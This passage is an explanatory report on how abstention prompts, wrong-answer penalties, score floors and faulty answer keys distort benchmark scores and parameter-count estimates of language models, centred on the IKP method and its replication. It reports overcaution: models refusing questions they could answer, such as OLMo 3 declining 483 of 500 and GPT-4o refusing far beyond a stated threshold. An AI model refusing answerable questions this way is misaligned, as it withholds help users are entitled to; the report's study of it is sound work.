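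Earlier studies that Moon summarizes found similar effects. In 2026, Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain changed refusals more than the size of the penalty did. Ling and colleagues found that adding "Unknown" as an option inflated refusals on true-or-false questions. Zong and colleagues found that an explicit "I don't know" instruction sharply reduced the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models refused more as the stated threshold rose. However, GPT-4o refused 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%, which suggests it was far too cautious for the instruction.

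Models may fail to adjust to the penalty because they have no good estimate of their own confidence. To test this, Moon showed each model 50 questions with its own answers, stated the probability that each answer was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Poor confidence estimates therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although some models considered their own opinion of the answer as well as the stated probability.

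Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they answered ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased each model's refusals by only about 3 points. A model that applies a threshold to a probability in the prompt evidently won't necessarily apply it to its own answers.

### Retrieval products scored without being told

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products that search a collection of documents before they answer. In August 2026 they asked each product the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified three times, then scored the answers with a penalty of 4. The prompts didn't mention the scoring, because they wanted to measure the products' usual behavior.

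| Product | Correct | Refused | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 4 | Score at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google, with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Google's product gave the most correct answers, but OpenAI's ranked first at every penalty, and Google's fell to third at a penalty of 9. All three were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they attempted, so they differed mainly in how often they refused.

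Part of the change in ranking comes from how Do Rosario and colleagues scored 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents. They counted any answer to these as wrong, even a correct one. Google's product answered them in 53 of 54 attempts and was right 33 times, which they attribute to the underlying model's memory. The rule makes sense for a product that is supposed to rely on its documents, but it penalizes stored knowledge. Without it, Google's product would have ranked first at a penalty of 1, scoring about 0.94 to OpenAI's 0.93.

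The study measured stored knowledge only once, by running GPT-5.4 without documents. The model answered 28.6% of the questions correctly and about 55% incorrectly, and refused 16%, for a score of −1.93 at a penalty of 4 per wrong answer. If 5% of its guesses succeed, correcting for luck should subtract about 3 percentage points, leaving roughly 26%, whereas the penalty subtracted about 222 points.

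The prompts told OpenAI's and Google's products how to decline but did not tell CustomGPT.ai's, which still refused most often. Its refusals therefore reflect its own design more than the wording of the prompt. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai and disclose this conflict of interest. Their product came last of the three at the penalty they had chosen.

### Choosing an instruction for a knowledge estimate

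A neutral prompt contains only the question, with no instructions about refusing or scoring, so it shows what a model does by default. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is closest to ordinary use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold. The results may underestimate the knowledge of any model that refuses by default.

Inviting models to abstain usually lowers the count of correct answers further, by an amount that varies between models. With no rule, OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) refused 1% of Moon's questions and Tulu 3 refused 2%. Adding the "I abstain" line raised these rates to 81% and 23%, so the two models were no longer easy to compare.

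Many of the extra refusals were on questions whose answers the model had stored. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 refused 483 of 500 questions. When told never to abstain, it answered about 155 of those 483 (32%) correctly.

Stating a penalty is useful for testing whether a model adjusts to the stakes, but current models do not follow the penalty closely enough for it to be relied on when estimating what they know. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, OLMo 3 got 6% right when it was given no rule. When it was told of a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 24 questions and got them all wrong.

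A demand to answer sets the threshold to zero, so the model doesn't have to judge its own confidence. Kalai and colleagues' results for two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how much this can matter:

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Neutral | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Neutral | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
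| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini appeared to know more with the neutral prompt, but GPT-5 mini appeared to know more when both models were told they had to answer. Some of GPT-5 mini's additional correct answers must be lucky guesses, but a penalty of 0.05 would lower both models' scores by about 4 points and leave GPT-5 mini ahead. Demanding an answer and then applying a small correction for luck is therefore the most promising of the four approaches to estimating stored knowledge, provided that the model complies with the demand.

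The tester can also have each model answer every question, then apply the same confidence threshold to all of them. Moon asked each model in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and discarded answers below the threshold. The share of answers kept fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The conversion did not always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the models scored worse than if they had refused everything.

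IKP invites models to admit ignorance only in its questions about computer scientists. Moon's similar invitation raised the average refusal rate from 4% to 55%, though the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

If the invitation makes a model refuse a fifth of the 259 researcher questions in tiers 5 to 7, and the model would have answered all the refused questions correctly, its overall score falls by 3.7 percentage points and its estimated size is too low by a factor of 1.7. The size curve already includes the invitation's average effect, because the open-weight models received the same prompts. The error therefore depends on how far a model's reaction differs from theirs. Li attributes the gaps between models from the same vendor to differences in training, including post-training, and different reactions to the invitation could explain part of those gaps. A tester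 could check this by asking the researcher questions with and without the invitation.

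## Refitting the size curve under different penalties

A tester who has kept the models' replies can rescore them with any penalty without asking the questions again. To convert the new score into a size estimate, the tester must also refit the size curve, because the penalty lowers the scores of the open-weight models that define it.

### The procedure

1. Choose a penalty k. For every model of known size, take the share of correct answers in each tier, subtract k times the share of wrong ones, and average the tiers.
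2. Fit a new line, A = α · log₁₀(N) + β, to these scores, where N is the parameter count in billions.
3. Rescore the target model with the same k.
4. Solve for its size with the new slope and intercept: N = 10^((A − β)/α).

Li followed this procedure for IKP, but also raised a model's score in a tier to zero whenever a penalty made it negative. This rule is known as a score floor.

Claude Opus 4.7 scores 67.6% without a penalty, which gives an estimate of 538 billion parameters. With k = 1 its score is about 63.6%. The refitted line has a slope of 0.165, and the published estimates imply an intercept of about 0.128. The calculation is then:

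1. 0.636 − 0.128 = 0.508
2. 0.508 / 0.165 = 3.08
3. 10^3.08 ≈ 1,200 billion, or 1.2 trillion parameters

After refitting, the penalty more than doubles the estimate. A tester who forgot to refit would get about 300 billion by using the penalized score with the old curve, and would wrongly conclude that the penalty nearly halves the estimate.

Scores and curves from different fits are easy to mix up. The guide to the released software, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), gives k = 0 as the default, but one paragraph still describes a penalty of 1. The guide's sample output shows GPT-4.1 with a score of 63.9% and an estimated 400 billion parameters, whereas the paper has 77.2% and 2.2 trillion. The guide's curve, with a slope of 0.149 and an intercept of 0.218, also differs slightly from the paper's. Entering the paper's score for GPT-4.1 into the guide's curve gives 5.2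 trillion parameters, so the score and the curve need to come from the same fit.

### Why a refusing model's estimate rises

The table compares the change in four commercial models' scores with the change in the curve. The scores at k = 1 are approximate because they come from rounded tier results.

| | Score at k = 0 | Score at k = 1 | Change in points | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 63.6% | −4 | 538 billion → 1.2 trillion |
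| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 73.4% | −7 | 3.5 → 4.8 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 75.0% | −8 | 5.3 → 5.7 trillion |
| Size curve at 1 trillion parameters | 71.9% | 62.3% | −10 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 63.3% | −14 | 2.2 → 1.2 trillion |

A model's estimate rises if its score falls by less than the curve does. Opus 4.7 refuses most of the hard questions it can't answer, so it loses few points for wrong answers. Many open-weight models guess instead, and their falling scores pull the curve down. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gets 64% of tier 4 and 91% of tier 7 wrong, and its score drops from 46.5% to about 31.6%. The estimate for Opus 4.7 more than doubles because of how other models answered, and its own replies provide no new evidence that it knows more.

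A little algebra shows how much credit this gives for refusals. Let c, w and r be the shares of correct, wrong and refused answers, which add up to 1. Replacing w with 1 − c − r gives

c − k·w = (1 + k) · [c + r · k/(1 + k)] − k

Multiplying by 1 + k and subtracting k affect every model's score in the same way, so the new line absorbs both, and only the part in square brackets affects size estimates. Apart from the effects of floors and half points, refitting with a penalty of k is therefore equivalent to leaving wrong answers unpenalized and awarding k/(1 + k) points for each refusal.

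At k = 1, a refusal earns half a point, as if the model knew the answers to half the questions it refused. Opus 4.7 got 59% of tier 5 right and refused 36%, so its score in that tier would rise by 18 percentage points, whether or not it knew any of the answers to the questions it refused.

### Results for five penalties

Li repeated the fit on the same 93 open-weight models with five values of k. The band factor is the width of the 90% prediction band on either side, and the typical error comes from leaving out each model in turn. Every row with a penalty uses score floors, because the results at the larger penalties are very different without them.

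| Penalty k | Equivalent credit for a refusal | R² | Band factor | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.910 | 3.20 | 1.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.936 | 2.64 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.935 | 2.65 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.934 | 2.68 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.920 | 2.99 | 1.68 |

The estimates for commercial models change much more than the quality of the fit:

| Penalty k | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
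|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 538 billion |
| 0.25 | 4.6 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 761 billion |
| 0.5 | 5.2 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 916 billion |
| 1 | 5.7 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 5.4 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The estimated size of Opus 4.7 nearly triples, and the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, falls by about two fifths. The estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro hardly changes because its score falls about as fast as the curve.

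The first version of IKP, which used a different question set and 89 open-weight models, showed a similar pattern. In a comment on *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li listed estimates for Opus 4.7 of 1.7, 2.8 and 3.6 trillion parameters at penalties (k) of 0, 0.5 and 1, and estimates for GPT-5.5 of 7.6, 8.3 and 8.8 trillion. These estimates were much higher than in the revised version, but the one for Opus 4.7 again roughly doubled between k = 0 and k = 1, while the one for GPT-5.5 changed little.

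### Does a penalty improve the fit?

A penalty of k = 0.25 reduces the share of variation that the line leaves unexplained from 9.0% to 6.4%, a drop of more than a quarter. The top of the prediction band is about 10 times the bottom without a penalty and 7 times the bottom with one. Li argues that a penalty does not materially improve the fit, since R² varies by no more than 0.03, but this understates the change because R² was already close to its maximum of 1.

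Elsewhere in the paper, Li describes a smaller gain as an improvement. Removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910 and narrowed the band factor from 3.45 to 3.20. A penalty of 0.25 improves both figures by about twice as much. Without the floors, R² is still 0.931, so most of its gain remains.

The typical error, however, stays at 1.48 with a penalty of 0.25 and gets worse with larger ones. R² and the band depend heavily on the worst misses, whereas the median reflects the model in the middle. Two open-weight models illustrate how these measures can diverge:

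| Model | True size | Estimate at k = 0 | Estimate at k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, with thinking | 357 billion | 1.0 trillion | about 770 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 25 billion | about 17 billion |

Both models guess at most of the hard questions they can't answer. The penalty brings a large overestimate for GLM-4.6 closer to the truth but makes a nearly exact estimate for Gemma less accurate. Some of the overall gain may also be chance, because many of the 93 models are closely related. A mild penalty probably improves the fit, but mainly by reducing large errors.

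Changing the penalty reorders the models in Li's table, although he also writes that it preserves their order. GPT-4.1 starts with an estimate four times that of Opus 4.7, ties with it at k = 1 and falls behind at k = 2. Claude Fable 5 also overtakes GPT-5.5 Pro at k = 2. Li acknowledges in a figure caption in the same appendix that the estimates "re-order by vendor". The prediction bands for these models overlap, so neither order is certain, but which company appears to have the largest model depends on k.

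In another passage, Li suggests that a mild penalty largely reverses the apparent decline across recent Claude Opus models. Applying the refitted lines to his tier results gives these approximate estimates:

| Model | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 892 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 538 billion | 760 billion | 1.2 trillion |
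| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 370 billion | 630 billion |

The penalty narrows the gaps between the models' estimated sizes without changing their order. The ratio of Opus 4.6's estimated size to Opus 4.8's falls from 5.5 to 2.7. Even at k = 2, the estimate for Opus 4.7 only matches the one for Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.8 still has the smallest estimate. Refusals may well explain the decline, as Li believes, but these results don't show that they do.

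### Choosing a penalty

One approach is to choose the k that best fits the models of known size. In his comment on the replication, Li said he chose the settings for the first version by maximizing R² on open-weight models. Another commenter defended this standard, arguing that any scoring formula is arbitrary and that what matters is how well it predicts the sizes of known models. This approach has the advantage of using the only sizes anyone outside the companies can check.

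In the revised version, this approach favors k = 0.25, which has the highest R², the narrowest band and the joint lowest typical error. But raising k from 0.25 to 1 only lowers R² from 0.936 to 0.934, while it raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 from 761 billion to 1.2 trillion. The difference in R² is too small to justify choosing one estimate over the other.

The best penalty also depends on which open-weight models the tester includes. Li's comment gives results for the first version with score floors:

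| Penalty k | R², all 89 models | R², 37 mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.908 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 | 0.920 | 0.777 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.792 |

R² is slightly higher with a penalty of 0.5 for the full set, and higher with a penalty of 1 for the mixture-of-experts models. The penalty affects R² much more in the smaller set because mixture-of-experts models cover a narrower range of sizes, so differences in how they answer account for more of the variation in their scores. Li notes that many people believe the leading commercial models are of this type. That is not a strong reason to prefer the second column, because it covers only 37 models, and models with the same architecture can differ in when they refuse to answer.

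Sturb and LawrenceC also tried k = 0.25 in their replication of the first version. It fitted the open-weight models better than the original settings, with an R² of 0.925, but gave estimates for commercial models that "seemed quite low to us". This impression is a poor reason to reject a penalty, because nobody outside the companies knows the true sizes. Choosing settings that give plausible estimates would build the tester's expectations into the result. Sturb and LawrenceC acknowledge that these settings are hard to choose in a principled way.

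A second approach is to minimize the number of adjustable settings, which is why Li now uses k = 0. Without a penalty, no tier score can be negative, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether to use floors either. Li wants an estimator that "a reader cannot tune toward a desired answer". His concern is justified, since his floored estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 7.3 trillion parameters at k = 0 to 34.5 trillion at k = 2. Gemini is an extreme case because it was used to help define tier 6. The estimate for GPT-5.5 stays between 4.1 and 4.9 trillion over the same range of k.

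A fixed rule makes the results harder to manipulate, but k = 0 gives refusals no credit, which is right only if the model knew none of the answers it withheld. Li's rule also allows a penalty that materially improves the fit, and the narrower band at k = 0.25 arguably meets that condition.

The third approach sets the penalty k to g/(1 − g), where g is the chance that a guess succeeds. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring schemes for language models, uses the multiple-choice version of this rule. A tester can set this penalty by studying the questions and the guesses, without looking at any size estimate. If a guess has a 5% chance of succeeding, k is about 0.05. Li did not test that value, but interpolating between his first two rows gives roughly 580 billion parameters for Opus 4.7 and 2.1 trillion for GPT-4.1, close to the estimates without a penalty.

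The third approach has the clearest justification for estimating stored knowledge, and k = 0 is a reasonable approximation when lucky guesses are rare. Neither solves the refusal problem. Results at larger penalties show how much an estimate depends on the treatment of refusals, but they should not replace the main estimate just because the curve fits slightly better.

### Why open-weight models cannot settle the choice

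Suppose that none of the open-weight models ever refused a question. Every answer would be right or wrong, so w would equal 1 − c, and a penalized score would be

c − k(1 − c) = (1 + k)c − k

This is linear in c, so without floors R² would be the same at every penalty. The estimate for a commercial model that often refuses would still rise with k, and the fit would not help determine which estimate was right.

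Real open-weight models refuse some questions, so their R² provides some information about k. Maximizing R² in effect finds the credit per refusal that works best for those models on average. At k = 0.25 this credit is 0.20, which is more than lucky guesses alone would justify for most obscure questions. This is probably because some open-weight models refuse questions they could answer, and the credit partly makes up for those refusals.

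A commercial model may know the answers to a much larger or smaller share of the questions it refuses. If that share is q, each refusal should get a credit of q, which corresponds to a penalty of q/(1 − q). Li's tier 5 results with and without thinking give a rough idea of how much q varies. Each row shows the change when a model switches to the setting in which it refuses less.

| Model | Fall in refusals | Rise in correct answers | Implied q | Corresponding k |
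|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 points | 29 points | 83% | about 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60 points | 50 points | 83% | 5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 26 points | 7 points | 27% | about 0.4 |

These figures cover only the refusals that disappeared, and thinking may have helped DeepSeek V4 Pro recall some facts. Even so, the implied penalties differ by more than a factor of ten, and two are well beyond the largest Li tried. The share of withheld answers that a model knows probably also falls as questions get harder, so a single k could give too little credit in tier 5 and too much in tier 7.

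Li's choice of open-weight models makes the problem worse, because he left out what he calls pathological refusers before fitting the curve. This is sensible for a curve meant to describe typical models, but it removes examples that might have shown how to correct for unusually frequent refusals. A penalty that fits the remaining models well has had little testing on models that refuse as often as Claude Sonnet 4, which refused 84% of tier 5.

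Without a penalty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated size is about 22 times that of Sonnet 4. Using the refitted lines reduces the ratio to about 9 at k = 1 (roughly 1.5 trillion versus 170 billion parameters) and to about 5 at k = 2. A large enough penalty could make the estimates equal, but the models might differ in size, and it is impossible to tell whether they do from how well the curve fits other companies' models.

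## Score floors, faulty answer keys and judging errors

The first version of IKP, released in April 2026 with a penalty of 1, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely on Twitter. Corrections by Sturb and LawrenceC lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, mainly by removing a scoring rule that contradicted Li's written description.

### What the replication found

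Sturb and LawrenceC reran Li's published code and spent 8 to 10 hours each checking the results. They found two main faults. Li had written that "per-tier scores are not floored at zero in the released results", but the code raised every negative tier score to zero, and the paper's tables contained the raised scores. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed.

They removed the floors and the flagged questions, then refitted the size curve on the same 89 open-weight models. R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815 and the band factor rose from 3.0 to 5.7, so the new prediction band for GPT-5.5 ran from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion parameters. Their post attributes the lower R² to removing the floors alone, but Li later got 0.784 for that change, so 0.815 probably reflects both corrections.

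| Model | True size | April estimate | Estimate after both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with thinking | undisclosed | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | undisclosed | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
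| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion |

Although the corrected curve has a lower R², its estimates are closer to the true sizes for three of the four models of known size in the table, and slightly further off for DeepSeek V3. Four models are too few to show that the corrected curve is better for large models, but they show that a lower R² over all sizes doesn't necessarily mean worse estimates for the largest models.

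### How a floor inflates large estimates

With a penalty k, a tier score is negative when a model's accuracy on the questions it attempts is below break-even, which is 50% at k = 1. Small models that guess fall below 50% in most tiers. In the April results, Gemma 3 12B scored exactly zero in five of the seven tiers.

An invented quiz with three tiers and a penalty of 1 shows what follows. Every model answers every question.

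| Model | Correct in each tier | Tier scores | Average without floors | Average with floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 90, 20, 0% | 80, −60, −100 | −26.7 | 26.7 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 100, 90, 50% | 100, 80, 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Undisclosed size | 100, 95, 65% | 100, 90, 30 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

1. The floors raise the small model's average by 53 points and leave the other two unchanged.
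2. The line through the two models of known size becomes flatter. A tenfold increase in size adds 28.9 points without floors and only 11.1 with them.
3. The undisclosed model scores 13.3 points more than the 1-trillion model. Without floors, that is 13.3/28.9 = 0.46 powers of ten, which gives 2.9 trillion parameters. With floors it is 13.3/11.1 = 1.2 powers of ten, or 16 trillion.

Below the 1-trillion point, the flatter line lowers estimates instead. A model with an average of 50 and no negative tiers would be estimated at 450 billion without floors and 126 billion with them. This helps explain why the estimate for DeepSeek R1 rose in the replication while those for the top commercial models fell.

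Score floors also flatten the relationship between model size and score in the real data. Sturb and LawrenceC report that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters averaged about 5% with floors and −39% without, while those with more than 500 billion averaged 57% with floors and 51% without. A tenfold increase in size added 14.7 points with floors and about 28 without.

The floors also produced the nearly universal zeros in tier 7 by raising scores that the penalty had pushed below zero. In April, Li interpreted those zeros as a hard ceiling on what models can store, arguing that the web mentions tier 7 facts too rarely for a model of any size to learn them. Li has since withdrawn the claim.

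### Ten versions of the same estimate

The commenter who wanted to judge scoring formulas by how well they predict known sizes also questioned why removing the floors should count as a correction, since it made the curve's predictions much worse.

A sensible argument for floors is that they limit how much a small model loses by guessing in tiers where it knows almost nothing. If the invented quiz included another 1-billion model with the same knowledge that declined the questions it couldn't answer, its tier scores would be 90, 20 and 0, for an average of 36.7. Without floors, it would score 63 points more than the model that guesses, a 150-fold difference in estimated size. With floors, the gap would be 10 points, or an 8-fold difference. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the two models would tie and floors would have no effect.

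Li replied that he had produced the paper, code, dataset and website in about four days with AI agents and without outside review, and he accepted the criticism of their quality. He then listed estimates under ten combinations of penalty, floors and open-weight models. The GPT-5.5 figures are for the model without thinking, whose April estimate was 8.8 trillion.

| Open-weight models | Penalty k | Floors | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
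|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 | 0 | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 15.1 trillion |
| All 89 | 0.5 | yes | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 26.7 trillion |
| All 89 | 0.5 | no | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 8.6 trillion |
| All 89 | 1 | yes | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 40.8 trillion |
| All 89 | 1 | no | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 6.4 trillion |
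| 37 mixture-of-experts | 0 | no effect | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 22.1 trillion |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.5 | yes | 0.777 | 8.4 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 26.9 trillion |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.5 | no | 0.826 | 4.2 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 12.3 trillion |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 1 | yes | 0.792 | 7.8 trillion | 3.4 trillion | 33.2 trillion |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 1 | no | 0.802 | 2.6 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 9.1 trillion |

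GPT-5.5's estimated size is either five times that of Opus 4.7 or the same, depending on the row. The table also roughly separates the effects of the replication's two corrections. Removing the floors at k = 1 lowers the GPT-5.5 estimate from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion, a factor of 4.6. Removing the flagged questions as well lowers it to 1.46 trillion, a further factor of only 1.3.

The commenter's objection holds for the full set of 89 models but not for the mixture-of-experts models, whose R² is higher without floors at both penalties. The benefit of floors therefore seems to come mostly from small models, which are the least useful for estimating the size of a very large one.

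Sturb and LawrenceC concluded that the floors largely caused the multi-trillion estimates. That is true at a penalty of 1, but Li's first row still gives 7.6 trillion with neither a penalty nor working floors. The low figure of 1.9 trillion needs a separate explanation.

The explanation is that, without floors, refitting with a penalty of 1 in effect gives half a point for each refusal. A small model that can't answer any question in tier 7 correctly and declines them all would score 50% for the tier. Nearly all of the fall from 7.6 to 1.9 trillion must therefore come from this credit, which raised the open-weight models' scores by more than it raised GPT-5.5's. The floors at k = 1 mostly offset this distortion with one in the opposite direction, which is why 8.8 trillion is so close to 7.6 trillion.

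The 1.5 trillion figure is therefore no better supported than the one it replaced. Sturb and LawrenceC themselves described the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices. Li agreed that "no single point estimate is honest" given this spread. He wrote that he should have reported a range, and that IKP could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

The April paper included a sensitivity test that made the results look more robust than they were. Li varied the penalty from 0 to 3, and R² stayed between 0.889 and 0.920. But Li kept the floors on throughout, so the test did not show how the results depended on them, and they were the setting that mattered most.

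The July 2026 revision gives results with and without floors. At k = 1, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.9 trillion with floors and 1.5 trillion without, compared with 4.7 trillion with no penalty. Floors hardly affect the fit at k = 0.25, but at k = 2 removing them lowers R² from 0.920 to 0.72. The break-even rule predicts this pattern, because a larger penalty pushes more tiers below zero.

Setting k to 0 removes the need to choose whether to use floors, but the estimates still depend on which questions and which open-weight models the tester uses. Li mentioned in his reply that using only the Wikidata questions, with a penalty of 1 and floors, would give an estimate of about 163 trillion parameters for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

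### Faulty answer keys

Most of the questions that Sturb and LawrenceC flagged involve shared names. They flagged 86 of the 345 questions about researchers because OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, lists at least two people with that name who each have 50 or more citations. They flagged 45 of the 557 Wikidata questions because at least three Wikidata entries have the same label, and two of the manually written questions because the answer was wrong or disputed. (These add up to 133, not the 131 they report.)

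A shared name does not always make a question ambiguous, since the wording may include a place or a date. On the other hand, the two replicators didn't have time to check every answer by hand, and some of the faults they came across have nothing to do with names:

- The key gives Dan Suciu's field as programming languages. His most cited and most recent work is on databases, but the judge marks that answer wrong.
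- The key dates the nursing school of the University of Texas at Austin to 1890. That school opened in Galveston. The university offered its first nursing courses in Austin in 1960 and formally took over the program in 1976.
- The key names Keokradong as the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer survey data favor Saka Haphong.

Li had audited the harder Wikidata questions before the April release, correcting four answers, rewording 64 questions and replacing 51. Some errors came from Wikidata, which still listed the headquarters of the streaming company Roku in a town it had left in 2019, and credited a Giacometti sculpture to the foundry that cast it. Others came from his own software, which recorded 1905 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum when Wikidata correctly had 1947. In his spot checks, about 95% of founding years were correct but only 25% of company headquarters were.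 He made about 120 checks across all types of fact, so the rates for individual types are rough.

Wrong answers in the key tend to collect in tier 7, because a wrong key makes even the best reference model appear to fail. When Li corrected five answers and re-sorted the questions using the reference models' replies, all five moved from tier 7 to tier 5. He also found 16 names in tier 7 that he could not match to any computer scientist. Their OpenAlex profiles belonged to chemists, virologists and others. Ambiguous names are spread more evenly, making up 22% to 31% of the researcher questions in every tier that has any.

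A penalty of k points for wrong answers increases the scoring error caused by a faulty answer key. A model that knows the true answer should score 1. If it gives that answer and the key is wrong, it scores −k, which is 1 + k too low. If it refuses, it scores 0, which is only 1 too low. At k = 1, answering truthfully therefore loses the model twice as many points as refusing.

Suppose 5% of the answer keys in tiers 5 to 7 are wrong and a model gives the true answer to half of the affected questions. Its overall score falls by 1.1 points with no penalty and by 2.1 points with a penalty of 1 (k = 1). Assuming the errors don't affect the open-weight models, the July curves with floors then underestimate the model's size by a factor of 1.17 with no penalty and 1.35 with the penalty. The error is larger with the penalty because the score loss is about twice as big, while floors keep the curve nearly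 as flat as it is with no penalty. Without floors, the penalty would also make the curve about twice as steep, which would cancel most of the difference.

Removing 89 questions for the July revision changed Li's no-penalty estimates for leading models by less than 5%. Faulty answer keys made the April results harder to trust, but they were a minor cause of the high estimates.

### Failed calls and hedged answers

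When a request to a model's server failed, one of the IKP scripts returned an empty reply, which the judge classified as a refusal. LawrenceC discovered this after running out of credit with the service that provided access to the models. GPT-4o mini appeared to refuse every question from tier 4 onwards.

Under the July scoring, a model that refused everything from tier 4 onwards could score at most 42.9%, even with perfect results in the first three tiers. That score corresponds to 15 billion parameters, while GPT-4o mini's actual score corresponds to about 92 billion.

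Whether the same failure raises or lowers a score depends on the scoring rule. GPT-4o mini answers many hard questions wrongly, so with a penalty of k = 1 and no floors, it would score about −23%, −64% and −55% in tiers 5, 6 and 7. An outage during those tiers would replace these scores with zeros and raise the model's overall score by 20 points. With floors, the outage wouldn't change the overall score, and with no penalty, it would lower it by 5 points.

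Hedged replies create a similar problem. Suppose a model replies that a researcher may work on computer security but that it isn't sure, and the correct field is operating systems. IKP's instructions for researcher questions define a refusal broadly enough to include replies that express uncertainty, so the judge could reasonably record either a refusal, worth 0, or a wrong answer, worth −k. If a model hedged this way on 10% of the questions in tiers 5 to 7 and was always wrong, the judge's choice would change its overall score by 4.3 points at k = 1. On the July curve, that would change the model's estimated size by a factor of 1.8, provided no tier's score falls below zero.

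With k = 0, a wrong hedged answer scores 0 whether the judge counts it as a refusal or as a wrong answer. The score of a correct hedged answer depends on the judge, which can treat it as a refusal or give it half a point or more. Li estimated from a manual audit that the judge errs on 0.1% to 0.2% of replies, but a low error rate under one set of instructions doesn't show that different instructions would give the same counts. Sturb and LawrenceC found the judge's prompt in at least six scripts, with slightly different wording each time.

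Hedging can also differ systematically between systems. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that search Korean policy reports before answering, and recorded refusals, hedges and answers separately. Their own system tended to hedge on questions that the reports could not answer. A simpler system refused those questions, but also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. With only two categories, the systems' relative refusal rates would have depended on whether hedges counted as refusals or answers. The test had only ten unanswerable questions, so the exact rates matter less than the contrast. Changing the background information given to the judge also changed some grades, even though the answers were identical.

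Writing style may affect IKP's half points too. According to Sturb and LawrenceC, Anthropic's models earned full credit on researcher questions about 16 percentage points more often than the median across developers. They suggest that Claude models tend to volunteer papers and affiliations, which the rules require for full credit. If the whole excess came from style turning half points into full points, it would raise the overall score by about 2 percentage points and the estimated model size by about a third. Some of the excess could instead reflect real knowledge.

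### How floors changed the effect of thinking

In April, Li generally reported the higher of a model's two estimates, with and without thinking. Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 5.3 trillion parameters with thinking and 2.4 trillion without, and Grok 4.20 at 540 billion with and 110 billion without. Sturb and LawrenceC found that their corrections reduced the ratio between the two estimates from 2.2 to 1.2 for Opus and from 4.9 to 3.9 for Grok. They didn't have time to find out why.

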